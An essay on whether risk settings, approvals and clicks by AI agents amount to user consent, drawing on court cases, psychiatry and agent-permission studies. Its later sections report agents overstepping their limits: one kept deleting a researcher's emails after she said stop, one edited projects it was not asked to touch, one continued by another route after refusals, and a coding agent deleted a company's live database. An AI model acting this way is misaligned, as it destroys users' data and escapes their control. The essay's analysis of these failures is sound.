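In 2013, Planet49, a German online gaming company, ran a promotional lottery. The entry page had a pre-ticked box that let the company store cookies, small files used here to track what entrants did on advertisers' websites. Entrants who objected had to untick it. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. The court's press summary, *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019), adds that consent must be specific, so pressing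 the button to enter the lottery did not count as agreeing to cookies.

But the judgment also quotes the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lists "choosing technical settings" among the ways a person can consent and rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. A setting can therefore count as consent if the user actually chose it. The GDPR doesn't govern missed flights, but the distinction makes sense for them too, because an untouched default is no evidence of what the user wanted.

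Another part of Planet49's page was more like delegating a choice to an AI agent. To enter, people had to agree to hear from advertisers, and a link opened a list of 57 companies, each with its own "Unsubscribe" button. If an entrant didn't remove enough of them, Planet49 would choose up to 30 itself. When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that this was not valid consent to telephone advertising, because going through the list was so laborious that people were likely to give up and let the company choose, without knowing which firms' products they had agreed to hear about. An agent with 57 risk settings would face the same objection, since most users would let it decide and few could say what they had permitted.

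Since then, EU institutions have argued over whether one browser setting could express a person's choice on every website. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88b of the GDPR, which would let people express their privacy choices through an automatic signal that websites would have to follow. The negotiating position that the member states agreed on 21 October 2026 deletes the article, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Websites would instead have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Germany and France had opposed the signals, warning of harm to European business, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

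None of this is law yet. The European Parliament is working through more than 1,500 amendments and expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Negotiations can start only after that, and Parliament could still try to restore the browser signal.

In the United States, a signal called the Global Privacy Control already tells websites not to sell or share a visitor's data. California, Colorado, Connecticut and several other states have adopted it, and at least 385,000 websites support it, according to the IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU*. A blanket refusal like this is easy to justify, because it exposes the person to nothing new and she doesn't need to know the details of what she is refusing. A blanket acceptance is harder to justify, because what she has accepted depends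 on what a website or an agent later does. "Never book me a connection under ninety minutes" is therefore safer to apply mechanically than "accept up to 25%", although Ana may miss some cheap fares.

### Ulysses and his crew

The philosophy of self-binding starts from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast and pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. Lawyers and doctors call an arrangement a Ulysses contract when a person uses it to bind their later self, even if that later self objects.

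Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, gave the standard analysis of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, people bind themselves when they carry out one decision now to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. They must do this by setting something in motion in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. They must also do it by acting, so leaving a default untouched doesn't count either. A slider that Ana can move back in two taps barely qualifies, because it does almost nothing to stop her changing her mind.

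Elster had also treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he largely withdrew the comparison. People who write constitutions are mostly trying to bind others, such as their opponents and later generations. They also aren't reliably calm, because countries tend to write constitutions during crises. Both doubts apply to software. A limit that looks self-imposed may have been set by a parent or an employer to control someone else, and a user who locks a setting the morning after a heavy loss may be no wiser then than when they want it unlocked a month later.

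In psychiatry, the contracts are meant for people with severe illnesses that come and go. A patient with bipolar disorder might sign one while well, asking doctors to treat her when the next manic episode begins, even if she refuses at the time. She may still pass the usual test of competence at that stage, in which case doctors couldn't treat her against her will without the contract.

*Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* defends these contracts on four grounds. Competence comes in degrees, so a patient judged competent when she refuses treatment may still be less competent than when she signed. The contract protects what matters most to her. It restricts her only for a time, and she can change or cancel it later. And in some cases, letting a person come to harm is as bad as harming them. The argument covers only people who have relapsed before. This matters for consent because such a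 patient knows from experience what she is asking doctors to prevent.

Very little of this applies to Ana, who is as competent in June as she was in January and has since learned one important thing. It applies better to Joel, who has twice lost his savings by trading shares late at night. On a calm afternoon, he tells his investing agent to refuse any trade above $500 after midnight. His experience gives him good reason to distrust his judgement at that hour.

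In *Protecting Autonomy as Authenticity Using Ulysses Contracts* (2005), Theo van Willigenburg and Patrick Delaere accept Ulysses contracts but argue that they protect a patient's authenticity rather than her self-control, since a patient who hands control to her doctors is hardly governing herself. Authenticity here means being guided by the deep concerns that make her the person she is. On this view, a setting should be upheld against the user's later wishes only if it expresses such a concern. Joel's might, if the savings are for his children. A tolerance for tight connections almost certainly doesn't, and in June Ana's deeper concern was getting to the funeral, so authenticity counts against holding her to the number she set in January.

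### The later self's objection

All these defences assume that somebody can tell which self to side with. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted this. In one of his examples, a pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, even if she begs for it. When she begs, the doctor has two clear requests from the same person. It isn't obvious that the earlier request is more truly hers, particularly as the later one comes from the woman who is in pain.

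The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser raises a similar objection to advance directives that would deny contented dementia patients treatment they need. Such a patient may no longer share the values of the person who signed the directive, and Dresser thinks doctors should attend to the patient's current interests. If the later self has equal standing, the earlier decision has no authority merely because it came first.

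One reply is that this would make promises impossible, since anyone could escape a promise by pointing out that an earlier self had made it. But a promise binds because someone else holds a claim to it. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian who expects to inherit great estates and wants to give them to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. When he does ask, she may feel that the middle-aged man can't release her, because she gave her word to the young one. When Ana changes a travel setting, nobody is in the wife's position. Ana made no promise to the software, and the company loses nothing it was entitled to.

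A better reply is that the two selves have equal standing but may not be equally well placed to decide. Joel's judgement is worse at one in the morning than it was that afternoon, while Ana's judgement in June is as good as it was before and she has better information. When the later self is at least as competent and well informed as the earlier one, the later decision should prevail. The earlier decision can prevail only if the user foresaw a particular failure of judgement and set the limit to guard against it.

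### Cancelling, delaying and locking

Users must be able to revoke a setting that exposes them to risk. Ana permitted future purchases whose details she couldn't see, and being able to withdraw that permission is her main protection if she misjudged it. Withdrawing it must be easy and take effect immediately, but this only prevents later purchases. American rules generally let travellers cancel a flight without penalty within 24 hours, but only if they booked at least a week before departure, and people flying to a funeral usually have to book later than that. Permission to make irreversible purchases should therefore be narrower from the start.

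A limit meant to keep the user away from a risk doesn't work if the user can cancel it instantly. If Joel can lift his limit with one tap at one in the morning, it won't protect him on the nights when he needs it. But a limit he could never lift would also be wrong, because his finances and habits may change.

Gambling regulators have found workable compromises. In Britain, a customer who lowers a deposit limit at an online casino gets the lower limit as soon as practicable, but one who wants to raise it must wait 24 hours and then confirm. People who want a stronger restriction can join GAMSTOP, a national scheme that bars them from licensed gambling websites for a minimum of six months, one year or five years, with no early return. Washington State lets people decide, when they sign a mental health directive, whether they will be able to revoke it while incapacitated.

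AI agents could copy the casino rule almost unchanged. A user's request for less risk would take effect immediately, and a request for more risk would take effect a day later if the user had asked for that delay. The delay suits Joel, whose bad decisions are sudden. It wouldn't suit a person whose agent has to sell falling shares quickly, so the same rule shouldn't apply to everything the agent does.

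### The speed limiter in Riley v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Florida, described by the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Riley v. Tesla* (2025), shows what can happen when nobody has settled who may remove a limit. In March 2018, after 18-year-old Barrett Riley had been ticketed for driving at 112 mph in a 50 mph zone, his parents had Tesla's mechanics activate a limiter that held the Model S he drove to 85 mph. A few weeks later, Barrett took the car back and had the mechanics remove the limiter.

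On 8 May Barrett tried to overtake a friend on a curve with an advisory limit of 25 mph and lost control at 116 mph. The car hit concrete walls and a light pole and caught fire. Barrett and his front-seat passenger died.

James Riley sued on behalf of Barrett's estate, claiming that Tesla was negligent in removing the limiter and that the battery was defective. The parents said they wouldn't have let their son drive if they had known the limiter was off, according to JURIST's *Tesla found one percent negligent in fatal crash for disabling speed limiter* (2022). Tesla argued that no evidence showed the limiter would have prevented the crash. This was a serious argument, because even 85 mph is 60 mph too fast for that curve. The trial judge let the limiter claim go to the jury anyway and dismissed the battery claims.

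The jury put the damages at $10.5 million and divided the fault:

| Person or company | Share of fault |
|---|---|
| Barrett Riley | 90% |
| James Riley | 9% |
| Tesla | 1% |

Tesla therefore had to pay 1% of the total, or $105,000. The appeal concerned only the battery claims, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the trial judge's rulings on them in March 2025. The court had no reason to review the jury's percentages, so they remain one jury's view of one crash. Still, the jury found that a company can be at fault for removing a safety limit at the driver's request.

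Barrett's parents used the limiter to bind him, so he hadn't bound himself, though the limiter resembles a pre-commitment. Elster came to see the same pattern in constitutions, where some people bind others. If the limiter had been Barrett's own idea after the speeding ticket, the mechanics would have faced a true Ulysses problem, with the same customer asking for opposite things a few weeks apart. Instead, they received conflicting requests from the parents and the son, and acted on the most recent one.

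Later in 2018 Tesla released a speed limit mode that drivers can switch off only with a four-digit PIN, and dedicated it to Barrett. An AI agent that several people share also needs a way to restrict who can lift a limit, because it may take instructions from any of them. If a parent caps what a teenager's agent can spend and the teenager asks to spend more, the agent needs a record of who set the cap, and the parent should at least get a message if the cap is lifted.

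### Rehearsing a decision with an AI proxy

Resuscitation is a much harder decision than a booking, and people often have to make it in advance. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) studied whether an AI agent could make it for them. They built a prototype on OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68, most of whom had lived with a life-limiting illness or seen someone close to them live with one.

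Participants first told the agent which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how they would balance a longer life against pain and against cost. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each scenario, they decided whether to have CPR, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether the recommendation was right. They could revise their preferences before the next scenario.

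Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%), but this overstates how well it predicted their choices. In nine of those 65, the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then sided with it. The agent matched participants' own prior choices in 56 of 75 decisions, or about 75%, which is close to the 74% that Claude achieved when Ellis and Huang gave it people's earlier lottery choices. Human proxies misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to earlier research cited by Sim and colleagues. Those proxies were not working from answers given a few minutes earlier, so the comparison unfairly favors the agent.

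It is hard to know whether the nine reversals count as consent. The agent's reasons may have helped people see what they really wanted, and one woman said it gave her words for what she was feeling. But people may instead have deferred to a fluent explanation, and the study doesn't show which happened. Under the compromise between instructions and past choices, an agent would draft the user's risk setting. If the user then approved it, it would be similarly unclear whose preference the setting records.

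In the same study, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference during a single session. After the scenario about moving to a nursing home, one woman cut both of her ratings from 5 to 1. Participants said that details of the scenario had influenced 57 of the 75 decisions. If answers change this much within one session as the cases become concrete, a form that someone fills in once and never revisits is a poor guide to what they would want years later. The study had only 15 participants and used imaginary emergencies, so its results don't show how large the effect would be in real life.

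The rehearsal is the part that would have helped Ana. When she chose 25%, the company could have shown her a weekend with her sister, a job interview and a funeral, and asked whether she still wanted 25% for each. She would probably have made an exception then. The woman who cut her ratings said her confidence in the agent would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it. That is a sensible standard for any setting that has to last.

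### Four kinds of setting

How far a setting counts as consent depends heavily on how it was set. The table covers only competent adults and only whether the setting authorises later acts.

| Setting | Information | Scope | Voluntariness | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched default | Usually none; the user may not know the setting exists | Whatever the company decided | No evidence of a choice | Only for a user who finds it |
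| Chosen level | Good if the screen gave the odds and the likely loss | Cases like those the user had in mind | Good, unless an employer or the company left no real alternative | Good if a change takes effect at once |
| Questionnaire result | Users know their answers but not what the agent will do with them | Unclear, because the questions may concern imaginary bets | Users answered freely but may not have meant to permit anything | Weak until users can see and correct the result |
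| Locked limit | Good if it rests on the user's own experience | Clear, because it forbids certain acts | Good if the user asked for it; absent if someone else imposed it | Restricted on purpose, so it needs a delay or an end date |

A default that the user never changed is not consent, though it may still be a reasonable rule for the agent to follow. The company has imposed the risk that the default allows, and should answer for that choice. A risk level based on a questionnaire can become the user's choice if the agent uses the answers to write a plain statement of what it will do and the user approves it.

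A locked limit can be valid without authorising anything. Joel's ban on large trades after midnight doesn't permit the agent to make small ones, and if it loses $400 of his money at two in the morning, the company will have to point to some other permission. Of the four kinds of setting, only the chosen level gives an agent much authority to take risks. Ana's 25% was a chosen level. It was valid consent for the visits to her sister and would have remained so for years, provided the agent recognised that a funeral was different from those visits.

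## How people grant permission to AI agents in practice

Ana's 25% slider is imaginary. The major AI agents of late 2026 instead ask users to permit actions, such as buying something or deleting a file, and mostly leave users to judge the risk. A user can approve each action individually, give standing permission for a type of action, or let software approve the actions it classifies as safe.

### Approvals, standing permissions and automatic checks

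Users must approve each purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service for Dots. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*. Coding agents have also asked for repeated approval. In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, still asked by default before every file change and operating system command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

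A user can grant a standing permission once instead of approving each action separately. People who connect other apps to ChatGPT can choose "Always allow" for some actions. OpenAI doesn't offer this option for actions that need an additional safety review, and a saved approval doesn't override an employer's restrictions. The spending caps planned for ChatGPT Wallet would also be standing permissions.

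Users can also write limits into the request itself. xAI's guide to Grok Bot, *Approvals, security, and privacy*, recommends this for purchases, deletions and accepting legal terms, among other things. But an agent may not follow a limit that is stated only in words. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

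Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check of each action before it runs. The check is meant to block irreversible or destructive actions, and those that reach outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

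### What software practitioners look at

Software developers have had more practice with permission prompts than most people. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners in five countries and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

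Most judge a request by a few quick signs, such as whether it only reads data and whether it fits the task:

| Answer | Share of 107 practitioners |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to allow an action in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Less likely to allow the agent to delete files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to allow an action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
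| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never allow administrator-level access | 56.1% |

Fatigue and trust both reduce monitoring. About a third of respondents had become less careful with requests over time, and 31.8% watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Agents often display their reasoning as they work, but 42.1% sometimes skip it or read only part of it because of time, tiredness or the amount of text. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they read none of the reasoning.

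A log of clicks doesn't show which of these reasons applied, because a tired user and a trusting one both press "allow". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The same problem affects the earlier suggestion that an agent draft a description of its user's risk attitude from her past choices. If those choices include approvals she clicked through when tired, the description will partly reflect her tiredness.

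An agent's access settings can allow acts that the user doesn't want. One interviewee in the study gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. The access limits allowed those changes, but the user had consented only to acts that were both within those limits and part of the request.

Refusals can be just as unclear. Another interviewee refused several requests while debugging a program. The agent stopped asking and continued by a different route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this went against the refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object only to that step, or to anything that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues want tools that let users say which they mean.

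These accounts come from volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media. They are better evidence of how practitioners think about permission than of what they do when a prompt appears.

### Whether asking improves the decision

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they will say no when they have something substantial to judge.

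Anthropic also showed each of 1,053 paid testers a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The command would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers refused only six of those it missed.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may well be more careful with files they care about. But having little at stake can't easily explain why the testers refused less as a session went on, because their stakes were equally low throughout.

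In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the day's tasks and seven were overreach that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

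| Permission scheme | Average prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set rules in advance blocked the least overreach. They blocked significantly less than people who were asked to approve each action, but the difference from automated review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action.

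Yan can't say why. The people who saw those prompts may have been more permissive to begin with, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see them. But that doesn't explain why the group blocked less overall, since its total includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three schemes.

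Overreach was also sometimes welcome. Among participants who reviewed every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. Someone who reads "add $12 travel insurance" and approves it has consented to the insurance, even if it wasn't part of the original task. The blocking rate therefore measures how closely the agent was held to its instructions, which may differ from what people wanted.

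People refused permission far more often in this experiment than in Anthropic's. The tasks and participants differed too much for a strict comparison, but Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language. People are more likely to make a real decision when they see few prompts and can understand what is at stake.

Consent depends more on the attention behind each approval than on the number of approvals. An approval after fifty similar prompts gets about as little attention as the fingerprint pressed while stepping off a bus. Auto mode may protect a user better than her own reviewing, but she agrees to fewer individual acts under it. If she read the notice and kept auto mode on, she chose a tool that she knew would act without asking, but if she never noticed the change, she only left a default in place. A check designed to catch destructive commands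 might well let Ana's ticket through, because it was an ordinary purchase.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. He said the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. This deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds.

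Three months of reservations seemed to be gone. Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane, but by then the disruption had lasted 30 hours.

In Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab accepts that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". Abdelwahab also points out that the request was properly authenticated, so the system carried it out as it would have for a person. A hosting company can't investigate what its customer wants every time it receives a valid command, and most customers would hate it if it tried.

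Crane had permitted the agent to do a job in the staging environment. Deleting the live database was outside the scope of that job, however much access the agent had, just as a house-sitter with a full set of keys has no permission to sell anything in the house. Railway's argument explains why its system carried out the deletion, but it doesn't show that Crane had permitted it.

Accepting a risk requires knowing about it, so Crane's use of an agent with so much access doesn't by itself show that he accepted the risk of an unauthorised deletion. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." Railway conceded that its process hadn't made clear how much access each option gave, and that the easiest route gave more than the work required. Crane also said that he would keep using AI every day. If the same thing happened again with the same access, he could hardly say that he hadn't known the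 risk.

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) quotes a written "confession" in which the agent wrote "you never asked me to delete anything". This agrees with the other accounts, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is accurate.

Crane proposed requiring a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway instead relied on a delay. Its dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and the company extended this to the route the agent had used. A confirmation is better evidence of consent, provided that the person reads it. A delay doesn't show that the user consented, but it still protects users who have stopped reading prompts.

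### When an agent clicks "I agree"

Agents also accept terms for their users, often on pages the users never open. Suppose Ana asks her agent to book a kayak tour. On the booking page, the agent ticks a box releasing the operator from liability for its guides' negligence. Ana's confirmation gives only the time and the price. During the tour, a careless guide leads the group into a weir, and Ana breaks her wrist. Can the operator rely on the release?

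American law clearly allows software to form a contract. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) starts from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted. Under UETA, "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing what they do, can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" their actions or the resulting terms. UETA's official commentary generally attributes those actions to whoever uses the program. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made this way, provided the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

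The operator has a reasonable case for holding Ana to the release. She chose to send an agent, and she benefited from the booking. The operator may have had no way to know that software ticked the box. If she had ticked it herself without reading the release, a court would normally hold her to it as long as the page gave reasonable notice, so it would be odd if she could escape every unwelcome term by having an agent click for her. The operator could even argue that she was better informed than most customers, because her agent probably processed the whole page and most customers don't.

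Ana can reply that these statutes remove an objection to electronic contracts without making every term binding. Proskauer stresses that UETA leaves ordinary contract rules in place, including the requirements of notice and assent and the power to refuse unconscionable terms. The commentary also says that the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine", which assumes that the programmer and the user want the same thing. With an AI agent they may not, since a developer could build one that favours a business partner's offers over better ones. Ana can add that "book me a kayak tour" gave the agent authority to agree a price and a time, and that giving up the right to sue over an injury is a different kind of act.

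UETA's rule on errors would probably not help her. It lets a person undo a mistake they made while dealing with someone else's automated system, if that system gave them no chance to correct it. Her own agent ticked the box, and it did so correctly.

European law puts more weight on the limits of the user's permission. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, explains that an act normally binds the user only if it falls within the authority the agent was given. The main exception is apparent authority, where the other party could reasonably believe that the agent had permission. The EU's planned digital identity wallet could make these limits visible by carrying a certificate showing, for instance, that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. An operator who checked such a certificate would know that it did not cover waivers. Rida also rejects the idea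 that courts should expect more of consumers because software assists them, which weakens the argument that Ana was unusually well informed.

It is sensible to hold Ana to the terms that anyone booking a tour would expect, such as the price and the cancellation fee, but to require more before she loses a claim for injury, such as reading and approving the release herself or telling her agent in advance that it may accept such releases. Honest operators would then have to find a way to reach the customer behind the agent. That seems a modest burden for a business that takes people down rivers, and many already collect a signature at the dock.

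Even if a court enforced the release, the operator would win only on contract grounds, because the click couldn't show that Ana knew the danger and accepted it. Agency law often treats what a human agent learns on the job as known to the person they represent, and the operator might try to extend that rule to software. But implied assumption of risk usually depends on what the injured person herself understood, and Ana had never heard of the weir.

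If Ana had paid for the tour through ChatGPT Wallet, the record of her approval would be good evidence that she agreed to the tour and its price. It would show that she also agreed to the release only if the release had been on the screen. The screen could have included it in one more line: "By booking, you give up your right to sue if a guide's carelessness injures you."

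## Risks imposed on people who never agreed

The release that Ana's agent ticked could waive only Ana's own claim against the kayak operator. If the careless guide had also steered the group into a swimmer, nothing on the booking page would have weakened the swimmer's claim, because she hadn't agreed to anything. Many of the risks that machines take for their users fall partly on bystanders like her.

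### Why a user's consent stops with the user

Consenting means giving up a claim, and people can give up only their own claims. If Marcus lets his car steer while he reads messages, he can accept the risk that the car will injure him. But he can't waive a cyclist's claim not to be run over, no matter how well he understands the system or how carefully he chose its settings.

Parents sometimes consent for their young children, but they have a duty to act in the child's interest. Marcus has no such role in the cyclist's life. He wants to get to work sooner, and she would bear part of the risk.

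Going out on the road, knowing that cars are dangerous, shows at most that the cyclist accepted the ordinary risk of careful driving. Even that is weak evidence of consent, because she has to leave the house. She also can't see what setting a stranger has chosen in his car, and she would clearly prefer a cautious one.

### How courts treat bystanders

Stein compares five settings in which AI might injure someone, from private homes to public streets, and finds the defence of assumption of risk weakest against bystanders in public places. She cites an 1879 Vermont ruling that people who had not meant to watch a fireworks display had not assumed the risk of injury from it. She also cites *Barr v. Rivinius* (1978), in which a machine pushed by a road grader injured a bystander. The Illinois court found it "difficult to visualize a fact pattern" in which the defence could apply to a bystander.

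Stein's main AI example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving Uber test car hit Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road at night. Uber settled with her family. Stein points out that the company could not have relied on assumption of risk, since Herzberg had neither known about the technology's risks nor accepted them. A court might have considered reducing the damages under comparative fault because Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, but crossing a road carelessly does not amount to agreeing to take part in a test.

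Stein also describes an incident in China in which a robot moved onto a shopping-centre escalator and fell on two people. It would be hard to show that, by going shopping, they had chosen to share an escalator with a robot.

Courts have occasionally allowed the defence against bystanders. In *Kochin v. Eaton Corp.* (1992), a federal court in Indiana allowed it against a woman whose colleague had reversed a forklift into her. The court noted that the forklift's mirrors, flashing light and beeper were there to warn bystanders, not the driver. A company whose delivery robots beep on the pavement might try the same argument, but a pedestrian who hears the beep and stays on the pavement hasn't necessarily accepted being hit.

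Even an explicit warning may shift little of the blame to the person warned. A Connecticut electrician put his ladder too close to a robot under repair and refused to move it when workers warned him. The robot hit the ladder and he fell. A jury found him only 2% at fault and awarded him more than $3.5 million.

It is harder to say whether passengers have agreed to a risk. In the early days of motoring, Wisconsin courts held that a guest in a car accepted the risk from the driver's known inexperience and from any careless driving the guest had noticed without protesting. The state abandoned this rule in 1962, largely because drivers by then carried insurance. A friend who watches Marcus choose an aggressive driving setting and says nothing is in much the same position as those guests, but Marcus's daughter in the back seat is not.

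Bystanders can also sue manufacturers without proving negligence. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders should, if anything, have more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable maker. Florida extended strict liability to bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), after a reversing road grader killed a pedestrian.

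### Benavides v. Tesla

Most fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot have killed the Tesla driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). *Benavides v. Tesla* was unusual because the victims were outside the car.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system limited itself to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had stopped to look at the stars. She died, and he suffered broken bones and a brain injury.

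According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alert or brake. The two sides disagreed about which functions McGee had switched off by pressing the accelerator. In three months of owning the car, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

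McGee admitted he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. He also testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. If he had sued over his own injuries, a court would have had to decide whether he knew enough to have accepted the risk. Tesla could not use his knowledge as such a defence against Benavides and Angulo, and it was relevant only to how fault was divided.

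In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Condon (2025) reported in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

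Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Stempel at Reuters. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

Tesla's central argument is that McGee caused the crash. At trial, its lawyer pointed out that McGee had driven through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing, and that the difference this time was the dropped phone. Tesla also said that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

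Business groups supporting the appeal focus on the car's design. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three technologies that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber argues that these were not standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause collisions by making cars stop unnecessarily.

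The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, agreed that McGee was negligent but said that Tesla had made his negligence more dangerous. According to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025), he argued that Tesla let drivers keep using Autopilot after they showed signs of distraction, let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and gave it a name that encouraged too much trust. The point about industry standards can also be answered, because the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended after an earlier fatal crash that carmakers limit such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers' attention more effectively. The court's order records that Tesla did not respond.

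Causation is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their own experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone in any car. But a driver who has to steer has a strong reason not to reach for the floor. One expert, Mary Cummings, thought McGee had relied on the car to make up for his inattention, although she had no empirical study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

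The Chamber also relies on a test under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test suits a buyer who has read about a car's features, but Benavides had bought nothing and had no expectations of a stranger's Autopilot. Florida's alternative test suits her case better. Under that test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and a car that runs a stop sign foreseeably endangers people outside it.

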